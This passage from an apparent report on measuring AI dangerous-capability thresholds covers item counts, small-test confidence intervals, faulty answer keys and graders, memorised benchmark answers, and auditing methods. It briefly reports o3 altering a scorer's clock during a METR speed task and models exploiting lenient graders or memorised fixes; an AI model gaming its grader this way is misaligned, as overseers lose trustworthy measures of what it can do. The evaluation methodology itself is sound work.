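Real models tend to fall close to the break-even point. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. So with a single attempt per item, using a reference model typically doesn't reduce the number of items a test needs.

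Repeated attempts change this, because much of the disagreement between similar models is due to chance. Wang gives figures for models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The standard error of the difference between two models is 6 points with neither pairing nor averaging over attempts, 4 points with either one, and 1 to 2 points with both. Averaging alone would bring the standard error of a single model's score to about 3 points. A developer that can run many attempts per item and has a reference model similar to the new one should therefore prefer the paired comparison.

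Miller's formula for the number of items in a paired comparison covers both effects:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × ( ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B ) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, z₁ and z₂ come from the two error rates, and ω² is the variance between items of the difference between the models' chances of success. The two σ² terms are the variances within items for models A and B, which attempt each item K_A and K_B times. In Miller's example, the difference is 3 points, ω² is 1/9, and there is no noise within items. To detect the difference 80% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate, a test needs 969 items, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The assumption about noise is generous. If each model attempts each item once and each has a variance within items of 1/6, a figure Miller uses elsewhere, the answer is about 3,900. (Miller allows for a difference in either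 direction, so z₁ is 1.96 here. A threshold test that only asks whether a model is below the line can use 1.645.)

Writing more items can't remove the error in the specialists' average. Comparing the model with a reference model also avoids this error, because the comparison doesn't use that average.

But showing that a new model is no more than 5 points better than an old one helps only if the old one was at least 5 points below the threshold, and establishing that takes other evidence, such as expert testing. The developer also has to keep the same reference model across releases. If it compares each model with its predecessor and tolerates a 5-point rise each time, four releases could add 20 points without any comparison exceeding the limit.

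### Intervals for small tests

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, which holds that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for tests with many items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that many tests have too few items for it, especially specialized tests that experts must write.

They tested this by simulation, so that they knew the true scores. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated this set of 80,000 simulated tests five times. For every test they calculated intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's interval contained the true score. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals,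 which testers make by resampling their own results thousands of times, also contained the true score less than 95% of the time.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all true scores, and the usual interval is worst near the ends of the scale. For a model with a true score of 95%, the interval contains that score about 88% of the time on a 100-item test and only 64% of the time on a 20-item test. The 20-item figure is so low mainly because such a model gets every item right more than a third of the time. The estimated standard error is then √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

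Bowyer and colleagues discuss three replacements, all of which take a line or two of code:

- The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate true score instead of the measured one. It contains every candidate that the measured score does not contradict.
- The Bayesian interval starts by treating all true scores as equally likely and updates on the results. After S successes in n items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval runs between its 2.5% and 97.5% points.
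- The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution with no approximation.

To see how the exact method works, suppose a model gets 19 of 20 items right. The lower limit is the true score at which a model would get 19 or more right only 2.5% of the time. That means solving p²⁰ + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) = 0.025, which gives 75%. The upper limit is the true score at which a model would get 19 or fewer right 2.5% of the time, so 1 − p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 99.9%. For three possible results on a 20-item test, the 95% intervals are:

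| Correct out of 20 | Usual | Wilson | Bayesian | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% | 58% to 92% | 56% to 94% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 99.9% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% | 83% to 100% |

The choice of method can change the verdict. With 19 right and a cut score of 80%, the usual interval lies wholly above the cut score, so the verdict is "above". The other three intervals contain it, so the verdict is "undetermined". This caution is justified, because a model exactly at 80% would get at least 19 items right about 7% of the time.

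At low scores, the same fault can lead developers to clear models they should not. Suppose a developer sets its cut score at 20% because the tasks are long and dangerous, such as complete cyberattacks, and the model succeeds at one of 20 tasks. The usual interval stops at 15%, so the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold. But the exact interval runs up to 25%. A model exactly at the threshold would score this low 7% of the time, nearly three times the 2.5% that a 95% interval is supposed to allow on that side.

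Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact interval is wider than necessary on average. The exact interval may still be the better choice for a trigger decision, because its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true score is. The other two are accurate on average but can fall short at particular scores, and a developer needs reliable coverage at the cut score. The simulations also favored the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew true scores from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues reran them with other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage generally did not drop below that of the usual interval.

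Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also ran simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals. His software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items. He also found that the method Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired comparisons performs worse above about 125 items, so a developer shouldn't use it for a long test.

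A score for one part of a large test can be based on few items. FrontierMath has around 300 mathematics problems, but it divides them into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. If a developer reports five topic scores from the 100-item virology test, each score is based on only about 20 items.

### When the model never succeeds

Models often fail every item on the hardest tests, and developers take this as good evidence that the danger is far off. The exact method shows how good it is. If a model's true success rate is p, it fails all n items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with total failure, at a 5% error rate, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so:

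upper bound ≈ 3 / n

A model that fails all 100 tasks may therefore still have a success rate of up to 3%. For 20 tasks, the rule gives 15% (the exact figure is 14%). Ruling out a success rate of 1% requires about 300 tasks, and the model must fail all of them. The bound for a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, about 3.7/n.

Rates like these can matter when attackers lose little by failing. If a model breaks into 3% of targets of a certain kind, someone who tries 100 of them has a 95% chance of getting into at least one. The n in the formula is the number of different tasks. Running the same 20 tasks five times each still gives an n of 20, because the model may be unable to do those 20 but able to do others.

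Success on very hard tasks is much more informative than failure. Wang remarks that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would complain about a sample of one. The same applies when a threshold depends on whether a model can do something at all, as with the working attacks that OpenAI's Astra produced against a hardened browser. But Wang adds that a small test of very hard tasks provides almost no information while models fail it. Once models succeed at some tasks and fail at others, the test needs as many items as any other to measure their success rate precisely.

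### Error bars in published results

Developers could report these intervals with little extra work, but many results appear without them. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of the 445 articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date from 2018 to 2024 and cover academic benchmarks rather than developers' own threshold tests. The abstract of *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) still describes adoption as uneven.

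When developers do show error bars, the bars often extend one standard error each way, as in Google DeepMind's results for a mathematics system. In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo uses that example and points out that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, though readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to do so. METR was the only organization he came across that plotted 95% intervals.

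On a threshold test, error bars of one standard error can mislead readers about whether a model has crossed the threshold. A model that scores 75% on the 100-item virology test has a standard error of 4.3 points. An error bar of one standard error ends at 79%, just below the 80% cut score, so a reader will conclude that the model is below the threshold. The 95% interval extends to 83%, which includes the cut score.

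Some published error bars also leave out part of the error. Arawjo quotes a label in which Anthropic says it computed its error bars "by bootstrap sampling within problems". If that means redrawing the model's attempts at the same problems, as the wording suggests, the bars include the variation between attempts at each problem but omit the variation between problems. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 computer tasks, for the same omission. To check a result, a reader needs the number of items, the number of sources they came from, the number of attempts per item, and an explanation of what the error bars represent.

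### What items cost

The main obstacle to longer tests is the price of writing them. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $4,000 per contract. More than 60 mathematicians produced FrontierMath's roughly 300 problems. MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering, contains 75 competitions.

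At CUAD's price per document, a 110-item virology test would cost about $430,000 and a 420-item test about $1.6 million. Labeling a contract takes longer than writing a question, so the real costs may well be lower, but the larger test would still cost nearly four times as much. For a company that spends far more than this on training a model, money is probably less of a limit than the time the work takes and the small number of experts who can write questions about dangerous pathogens.

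Developers can lengthen a test more easily by writing variants of existing items or having a language model generate new ones. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed included items generated by language models. Qiu's results show that variants add little precision when they share a template, and someone still has to check the answer to each generated item. Choosing items of the right difficulty and stopping once the verdict is clear can reduce the number of items needed.

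## How wrong answer keys distort and cap scores

Label errors lower a capable model's score by an amount that extra items can't reduce. A short formula gives the size of that loss.

### From true score to observed score

Let e be the share of items with a label error. On the remaining items, which make up 1 − e of the test, a correct answer earns the point, and the model gives one with probability p, its true score. On the faulty items, the model earns the point only if its response matches the faulty key. Let q be the chance of that. Adding the two parts gives:

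observed score = (1 − e) × p + e × q

Suppose that 10 of the 100 virology items have faulty keys. A good model rarely gives the particular wrong answer in a faulty key, so assume it does so 5% of the time. A model with a true score of 85% then has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 77%. Its true score is above the 80% threshold, but the developer would expect to see a score below it. A model would need a true score of about 88% to have an expected score of 80%.

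| True score | Observed score with 10% label errors | Observed score with 25% label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| 85% | 77.0% | 65.0% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 68.8% |
| 100% | 90.5% | 76.3% |

The bottom row shows a ceiling close to 1 − e. With 25% label errors, a model that answered every correctly keyed item right would average about 76%. On a 100-item test with exactly 25 wrong keys, that model would need to match at least five of the wrong keys to score 80%, which would happen less than 1% of the time.

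The observed score also responds less to ability, because each extra point of true score adds only 1 − e points to it. With 10% label errors, a 5-point difference between two models shrinks to 4.5 points. A developer that knew e and q exactly could lower its cut score to compensate, but it would still need about 630 items to tell a true score of 75% from one of 80%, compared with about 420 on a test without label errors. With 25% label errors, it would need about 1,050.

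If a developer doesn't know that some answer keys are wrong, a longer test is more likely to misclassify a model at the threshold as below it. On the 100-item test, a score of 73 or less counts as below the threshold. The developer chose that cutoff so that a model exactly at the threshold would be misclassified 5% of the time. The wrong keys lower that model's average score to 72.5%, so it is misclassified more than half the time. With 400 items, scores vary less by chance, so the developer raises the cutoff to about 77%. The same model is then misclassified about 97% of the time.

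The chance that a model's answer matches the key on a faulty item, q, depends on what is wrong with the item. If the key is plainly wrong, q is close to zero for a strong model. If a question has two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, q may be about 50%. A test with 10% label errors, half of each kind, would have a ceiling of 92.5%.

### When specialists set the cut score on the same keys

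The missed crossing in the example assumes that 80% is the specialists' true score. If the specialists took the same test and the developer marked them with the same faulty keys, their average fell too. Let h be their true score. The gap that the developer observes is:

observed gap = (1 − e) × (p − h) + e × (q for the model − q for the specialists)

If the model and the specialists are equally likely to match a faulty key, the second term is zero. Specialists with a true score of 80% would have averaged 72.5%, the developer would have set the cut score there, and a model scoring 77% would correctly count as above it. The measured gap between the model and the specialists would still be a tenth smaller than the true gap, but it would be in the right direction.

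The value of q may well differ between the specialists and the model. Specialists may have learned from the same textbooks as the item writers and share their mistakes, or they may read an ambiguous question the way the writers meant it. If specialists match 30% of the faulty keys and the model matches 5%, the cut score comes out at 75%, and a model needs a true score of about 83% to reach it. The specialists may also have answered only the items in their own field, where the error rate could differ. And if the writers kept only items on which specialists agreed with the key, the specialists' average is too high. If the developer chose 80% by argument and no human took the test, the faulty keys lower the model's score but not the cut score.

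Comparing the new model with a reference model has the same weakness. Anthropic published an example with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The model scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks, some of which had ambiguous instructions or tight time limits. With corrected tasks and about four times as long to work, it scored 92.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3% under the same changes, so the gap between the models widened from about 14 points to 17. Anthropic changed the tasks and time limits together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

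### Error rates that auditors have found

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test, now 2,500 questions long, meant to be at the frontier of human knowledge. Later that year FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own agents and a team of experts. It found that 29% of the answers (95% interval ±3.7 points) conflicted with peer-reviewed research. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

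One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse read the pharmaceutical standard as applying the one-hour limit only to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a misleading slide online that leads AI research tools to the one-hour answer and may have misled the question's writer. A model can therefore match a wrong key without having seen the key, by relying on the same bad source as the writer.

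Scale AI, which helped create the test, ran its own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting a question as faulty when even one reviewer disagreed raised the figure to 25%. FutureHouse's interval of 3.7 points covers only sampling error, and the standard for counting a question as faulty matters more. A model that never matched a faulty answer in the key could score at most 71% at FutureHouse's error rate and 82% at Scale AI's 18% rate.

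A test's average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one subject. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They estimated that 6.49% of questions had errors overall, but 57% of the virology questions they analysed had errors. A developer that took its virology questions from MMLU and relied on the overall figure would have underestimated their error rate about ninefold.

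An independent audit in 2026 covered three harder tests: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro (which includes images). According to Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, up to 12% of the questions had formatting errors, wrong answer keys or several valid answers. Top models had stalled at 92% to 93% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, but scored around 98% on the cleaned tests.

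According to the formula, an error rate of about 6% would hold the models at 92.5% if their true score was 98% and they never matched a faulty key. If the error rate on GPQA Diamond was the full 12%, the models must have matched about half of the faulty keys, which could happen if many of those questions had two valid answers. The rise to 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing items that models fail raises scores whether or not the items are faulty. But the auditor published the reason for flagging each question, so others can check.

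Even careful expert vetting leaves many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, whose problems can take a researcher hours or days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrections and 12 removals. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The formula predicts this pattern when q is about the same for every model. A stable ranking is reassuring when the goal is to identify the best model, but a trigger decision compares one model with a fixed score, so the size of the error matters.

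### Why hard tests collect errors

People who build hard tests often discard the items that current models answer correctly. For Humanity's Last Exam, question writers had to confirm that leading models got each question wrong, but reviewers didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if it would take them more than five minutes. FutureHouse blamed this combination for the errors in the answer key.

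Keeping only the questions that a screening model fails raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model will usually fail even an easy question if its key is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys and that the model's answer matches a wrong key 5% of the time. The model then fails about 48 of those 50. If it answers 80% of the other 950 correctly, it fails 190 of them. Wrong keys therefore affect 20% of the questions kept, up from 5% of the drafts.

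The effect gets stronger as models improve. If the screening model answers half of the sound items correctly, 9% of the items in the final test have wrong answer keys, and if it answers 95% correctly, 50% do. A developer that keeps replacing easy items to stay ahead of its models will therefore concentrate errors in its test, unless it checks the items left after screening much more carefully than the draft items.

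### Graders that reject good work or accept bad work

Many threshold tests ask a model to do something, such as repair a program, and use an automatic grader in place of a stored answer. A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Let r be the share of valid solutions that it rejects and a the share of invalid solutions that it accepts. Then:

observed score = (1 − r) × p + a × (1 − p)

If a grader rejects 10% of valid solutions (r) and accepts 20% of invalid ones (a), a model with a true score of 50% scores 55%, and one with a true score of 95% scores 86.5%. The errors therefore raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones. A 5-point difference in true score shrinks to 3.5 points, and distinguishing a true score of 75% from one of 80% takes about 950 items. Rejecting valid solutions makes it harder to rule a capability out, since a low score may come from grading errors, and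 accepting invalid ones makes it harder to rule a capability in.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks from the section on item counts, has both faults. It grades answers with hidden software tests that came with the human programmers' original fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details that the task did not specify. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not ask for.

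OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject valid solutions than tests that accept invalid ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the second fault by strengthening the tests for about half of the 500 tasks and using them to check solutions from the 30 best agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the solutions that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right, that agent failed 37.8% of the tasks, and the old tests passed it on nearly half of those.

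Stronger tests can also reject correct fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recounts that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, *SWE-ABS* initially produced tests tied to particular details of the original fix, which Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove. Some rejections may still be wrong, so the 62.2% score could be too low. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports on an earlier effort that found far less inflation, about 2.3%, but had strengthened the tests for far fewer tasks.

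The gap is even wider when software maintainers judge the work. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing solutions from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR doesn't treat this as a hard limit on ability, because the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

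A grader can also accept a larger share of bad work when models learn to exploit it. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor recalls that o3 altered the scorer's clock when asked to speed up a program in one of METR's tests. He also audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose makers had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task. In one task, the agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them, but the finished files are in a visible folder, and the grader only checks that they end up in the right place.

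OpenAI had recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by humans judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, noting that such results inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In OpenAI's audit, human reviewers named leniency as the main problem in only 9.4% of tasks. The two audits may differ because OpenAI's screening used records of failed attempts, which seldom reveal a lenient grader.

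### Scores above the ceiling

If a model scores above 1 − e, it must be matching faulty keys. Setting p to 100% in the original formula gives the lowest rate at which it can be doing so:

smallest possible q = ( observed score − (1 − e) ) / e

OpenAI's reviewers found about 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%, as one would expect of models approaching such a limit. Two months after the audit, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 63% of the faulty ones, or about 51.

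One explanation is that it had memorised the original fixes, which are public. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible. In one of them, the grader required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some fixes, in places word for word. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* found that models could name the faulty file from the description alone up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% for software outside SWE-bench.

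Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain its model's gains. It had another Claude model estimate how likely each solution was to have come from memory, then rescored the models without the suspect tasks. At the main setting, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each SWE-bench test, the new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence that the new model is better than the old one, but it does not explain the high score, and Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with its model having memorised some of the harder tasks. The high score may also have innocent explanations. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a strong model may solve some by guessing the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, and the reviewers may have wrongly judged others to be faulty.

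A developer can learn very little from a score slightly above an estimated ceiling. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5% to 10% of GPQA Diamond questions are invalid and that the ceiling is about 95%. The best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* as of September 2026 was 95.45%, which is one correct answer above that ceiling on a 198-question test.

Memorised keys are a particular problem for a trigger decision because they can offset the points a model loses to label errors. On the virology test with 10% label errors, a model with a true score of 85% that rarely matches a faulty key scores 77%. A model with a true score of 75% that has memorised every faulty key scores 77.5%. The two scores are almost the same, but only the first model is past the threshold. A developer that knows which keys are faulty can tell the models apart by scoring those items separately, since the first would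 match about 5% of the faulty keys and the second would match all of them.

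## Auditing and repairing the answer key

To correct for wrong answer keys, or to score faulty items separately, a developer first needs experts to audit the test and identify the faulty items. The audit should happen before the new model takes the test, so that nobody can see which corrections would help or hurt the result.

### The steps of an audit

1. Choose which items to review. On a short test, review all of them.
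2. Have at least two experts answer each item independently, without seeing the answer key or any model's answer.
3. Compare their answers with the key. If any of them differ, give the item to another expert, who sees the competing answers and the reasons for each, in random order, without knowing which is the key.
4. Repair the item, drop it, or mark it as uncertain.
5. Rescore every model, and the specialists whose average set the cut score, on the new version.
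6. Number and freeze the version, and publish what changed and why.

In many audits, reviewers see the answer key from the start. For a test of database queries, *SALUS* (2026) had two PhD students independently judge whether each stored query answered its question. Two professors settled disagreements, and the team then rechecked every verdict that conflicted with outside error reports. Showing reviewers the key is quicker than having them answer blind, but a reviewer who sees a plausible answer first may accept it without working through the problem. Answering blind is practical on a short test. If a hard virology question takes an hour, two experts would each need 100 hours for 100 items.

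Repairs can also introduce new errors. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 106 of the 1,082 items in a test about long documents, and 38 of those corrections changed the question. One question asked for a company's "total debt" without specifying whether leases counted. Adding "all debt plus all lease liabilities" made clear that they did, but it also brought in $41 million of borrowings that the company disclosed only in a note. The final wording names the balance sheet lines to add up. Zhang dropped ten other questions because the collection held the wrong document under the file name.

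The developer should keep every answer that earlier models and specialists gave, so that it can re-mark those answers if only the key changes. If the question changes, all the models and specialists have to answer it again. Zhang publishes the original and corrected version of each item, usually with the page or calculation that settles it, so readers can dispute a correction.

Audits take much less work while the test is being written. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that reviewing all the labels in a set of scanned documents took seven annotators about two years.

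### How many items to review

A developer with a large test may want to review a random sample and estimate the error rate from it. If the rate is about 10% and the developer wants a 95% interval of 3 points each way, it needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 385 items

This assumes that the test is much longer than the sample. For a test of N items, the number falls to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), which is 334 items out of 2,500, 218 out of 500, and 80 out of 100. A developer with a 100-item test should therefore review all of it, because the last 20 items add little work. With a sample, the developer could only estimate how many keys are wrong and couldn't fix the ones in the unreviewed items. Even if experts check 30 items and find no errors, the error rate could still be almost 10%.

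On a large test, a random sample can show where to look next for errors. *LongBanana* (2026), a test of image generation, extends its checks to related labels whenever a random audit finds an error. The developer should leave errors found in these wider checks out of its estimate of the overall error rate, because the checks target labels that are likely to be wrong.

Reviewers also miss errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, had one annotator label images from part of ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition test, without seeing the existing labels. The annotator's answers implied that 41% of the labels were wrong, and correcting for errors the annotator missed raised the estimate to 57%. A developer can estimate how many errors its own reviewers miss by planting wrong answers in the key. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors and find 8 real ones, the test probably has about 10 real errors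 in total.

### Starting from the items that models miss

The cheapest way to find suspect items is to look at what strong models get wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did this for samples from fifteen older tests on which models already scored well. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. If the stored answer was wrong they corrected it, and if the question itself was faulty they removed it. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks. (They relabeled one of the fifteen, a test about images, in full.)

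The auditors removed 310 of the 3,062 questions in the fourteen text-only tests and corrected another 26, or 11% in total. The share of model failures caused by errors in the test ranged from zero on two program-generated logic tests to 93% on one arithmetic test. It was about half on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A failure is therefore a good reason to review a question but poor evidence that its key is wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) rightly says only that 107 medical questions warrant review. All twelve of its models missed them, but no clinician had checked them.

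If a developer reviews only the items that several models fail, more of the reviewed items will turn out to have wrong answer keys, but the review will miss more errors overall. Guo measured this on ImageNet, whose 50,000 validation images people have relabeled twice. Of the images that all 66 image classifiers got wrong, 61% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of all images. But there were only 1,892 such images, so by Guo's figures they included only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. Reviewing every image that a single classifier got wrong would have found roughly 60% of the wrong labels, but would have required inspecting a quarter of the images. Language models may behave differently, but a developer that reviews only the items every model fails should expect to leave many wrong keys in place.

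### Starting from odd response patterns

Better models should succeed on a sound item more often than weaker ones. If weak models pass an item and strong ones fail it, the key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to search for faulty items statistically. The method makes the usual assumption that a model's total score summarizes its ability, so success on any item should be positively correlated with success on every other item. It estimates these correlations from many models' results, averages them for each item, and flags the items with the lowest averages.

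Truong and colleagues applied the statistical method to nine tests, using results from 40 to 91 models, and people with relevant knowledge reviewed the 50 most suspicious items on each. On the test where the method did best, 84% of the flagged items had real flaws. The method also found errors that Vendrow and colleagues had missed when they searched through model failures. They had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and a reviewer working from the statistical flags found 16 more. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, which Vendrow and colleagues did not.

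The method needs many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organizations. A developer with a secret virology test would have to run it on its competitors' models, which could expose hazardous questions. A good item can also look odd because it draws on a different skill, such as interpreting a microscope image on a test that is mostly text.

Statistical methods also struggle when the same mistake runs through the whole test. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* trained a model on the existing labels and flagged those to which the model gave a low probability. This caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because the model had learned the mistaken convention.

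### Checking everything in stages

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and the reasoning behind the answer. As a further check, several models attempted the question eight times each. Internal experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged.

In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to flawed questions, models generated others, and internal experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. Zhai and colleagues released the remaining 689 as uncertain, with notes on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Not all of the 1,143 revisions fixed label errors, because some corrected only the reasoning, which doesn't affect a model's score.

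On the text-only questions, models scored roughly 8 to 11 points higher after the revisions. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33% to 43%. On the questions where the experts changed the wording or the answer, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Part of that gain could be circular, since models helped propose the repairs. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models they scored. But the Qwen model in their main results gained 8 points, no more than its competitors, so there is little sign that the revisions favored it.

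A full review is the best choice for a threshold test of 100 or even 400 items. Reviewers can still use model failures and odd response patterns to decide where to spend extra time.

### Why reviewing only the misses inflates the score

A developer has an obvious reason to check the key when its model misses an item, but not when the model passes. If experts review only the missed items, the score can never fall. A missed item stays missed if its key is right, correcting a wrong key may turn the miss into a pass, and dropping the item raises the percentage score. The model also keeps any points it earned by matching wrong keys.

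Suppose 10 of the 100 virology items have wrong keys. A model answers 70 of the other 90 correctly. On the 10 faulty items, it gives the correct answer 7 times and loses those 7 points. On the remaining 3, it gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| What the experts review | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 + 3 = 73% |
| Only the items it missed | 70 + 3 + 7 = 80% |
| All items | 70 + 7 = 77% |

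Reviewing only the misses brings the model up to the 80% cut score, although it answered only 77 items correctly. Selective review can also make a model look less capable than it is, which may be the worse error in a safety test. If the developer reviews only the items that its specialists missed, it inflates the cut score, and a model that has reached the threshold may appear to be below it. If it reviews only the new model's misses and then compares that model with a reference model, it exaggerates the new model's lead.

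The remedy is to review the passes too. On a test too long to review in full, a random sample of them is enough to correct the score:

corrected score = score after reviewing the misses − share of items passed × share of sampled passes that matched a wrong key

On a 1,000-item test with the same proportions, the model passes 730 items, 30 of them by matching a wrong key. If experts review 200 of the passes at random, they should find about 8 such matches, or 4%. Subtracting 0.73 × 4%, or 2.9 points, lowers the score from 80% to about 77%. Reviewing only a sample adds a standard error of about 0.9 points to the test's own.

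Zhang's corrections came only from questions that one system had answered confidently but failed. Zhang acknowledges that the overall error rate therefore remains unmeasured and that establishing it would require a random audit.

### When experts disagree

Competent experts often disagree about whether an answer in the key is wrong. Two human relabelings of ImageNet gave the same verdict on whether the label was wrong for only 86% of images, and the shares of labels judged wrong were 11.1% and 15.7%. Disagreement is likely to be at least as common on frontier virology questions, where the evidence may be limited.

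The developer should decide before the audit what counts as an error, and report how the error rate changes under a stricter or looser rule. If two answers are defensible, the developer can reword the question or accept either answer. Zhang warns that accepting more answers is risky, because if one of them is wrong, the mistake will go unnoticed. Zhang left about 95 items unchanged even though a capable system disagreed with the key, because Zhang could not prove the key wrong.

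Dropping every disputed item can make a test easier if experts disagree most about the hardest questions. It is more informative to show how much the disputed items could change the score. Suppose 8 of the 100 virology items remain uncertain and the model gets 74 of the other 92 right. Its score is 74% if its answers to all 8 are wrong, 82% if they are all right, and about 80% if the developer drops those items. So the developer can't claim that the model is clearly above or below an 80% cut score, even before considering sampling error.

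### Models as reviewers

Models can review thousands of items quickly, but there is little evidence that they can find wrong keys on hard tests. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of the questions it judged invalid really were. But about 93% of the faults were grading errors, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00", and only about two questions were ambiguous or had a wrong key. GSM8K is also a school-level test that leading models had already mastered.

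Guo got less encouraging results on ImageNet-A, another image test. One annotator, labeling the images blind, estimated that 10% of the existing labels were wrong. Two models acting as judges found only 4% wrong and missed most of the errors.

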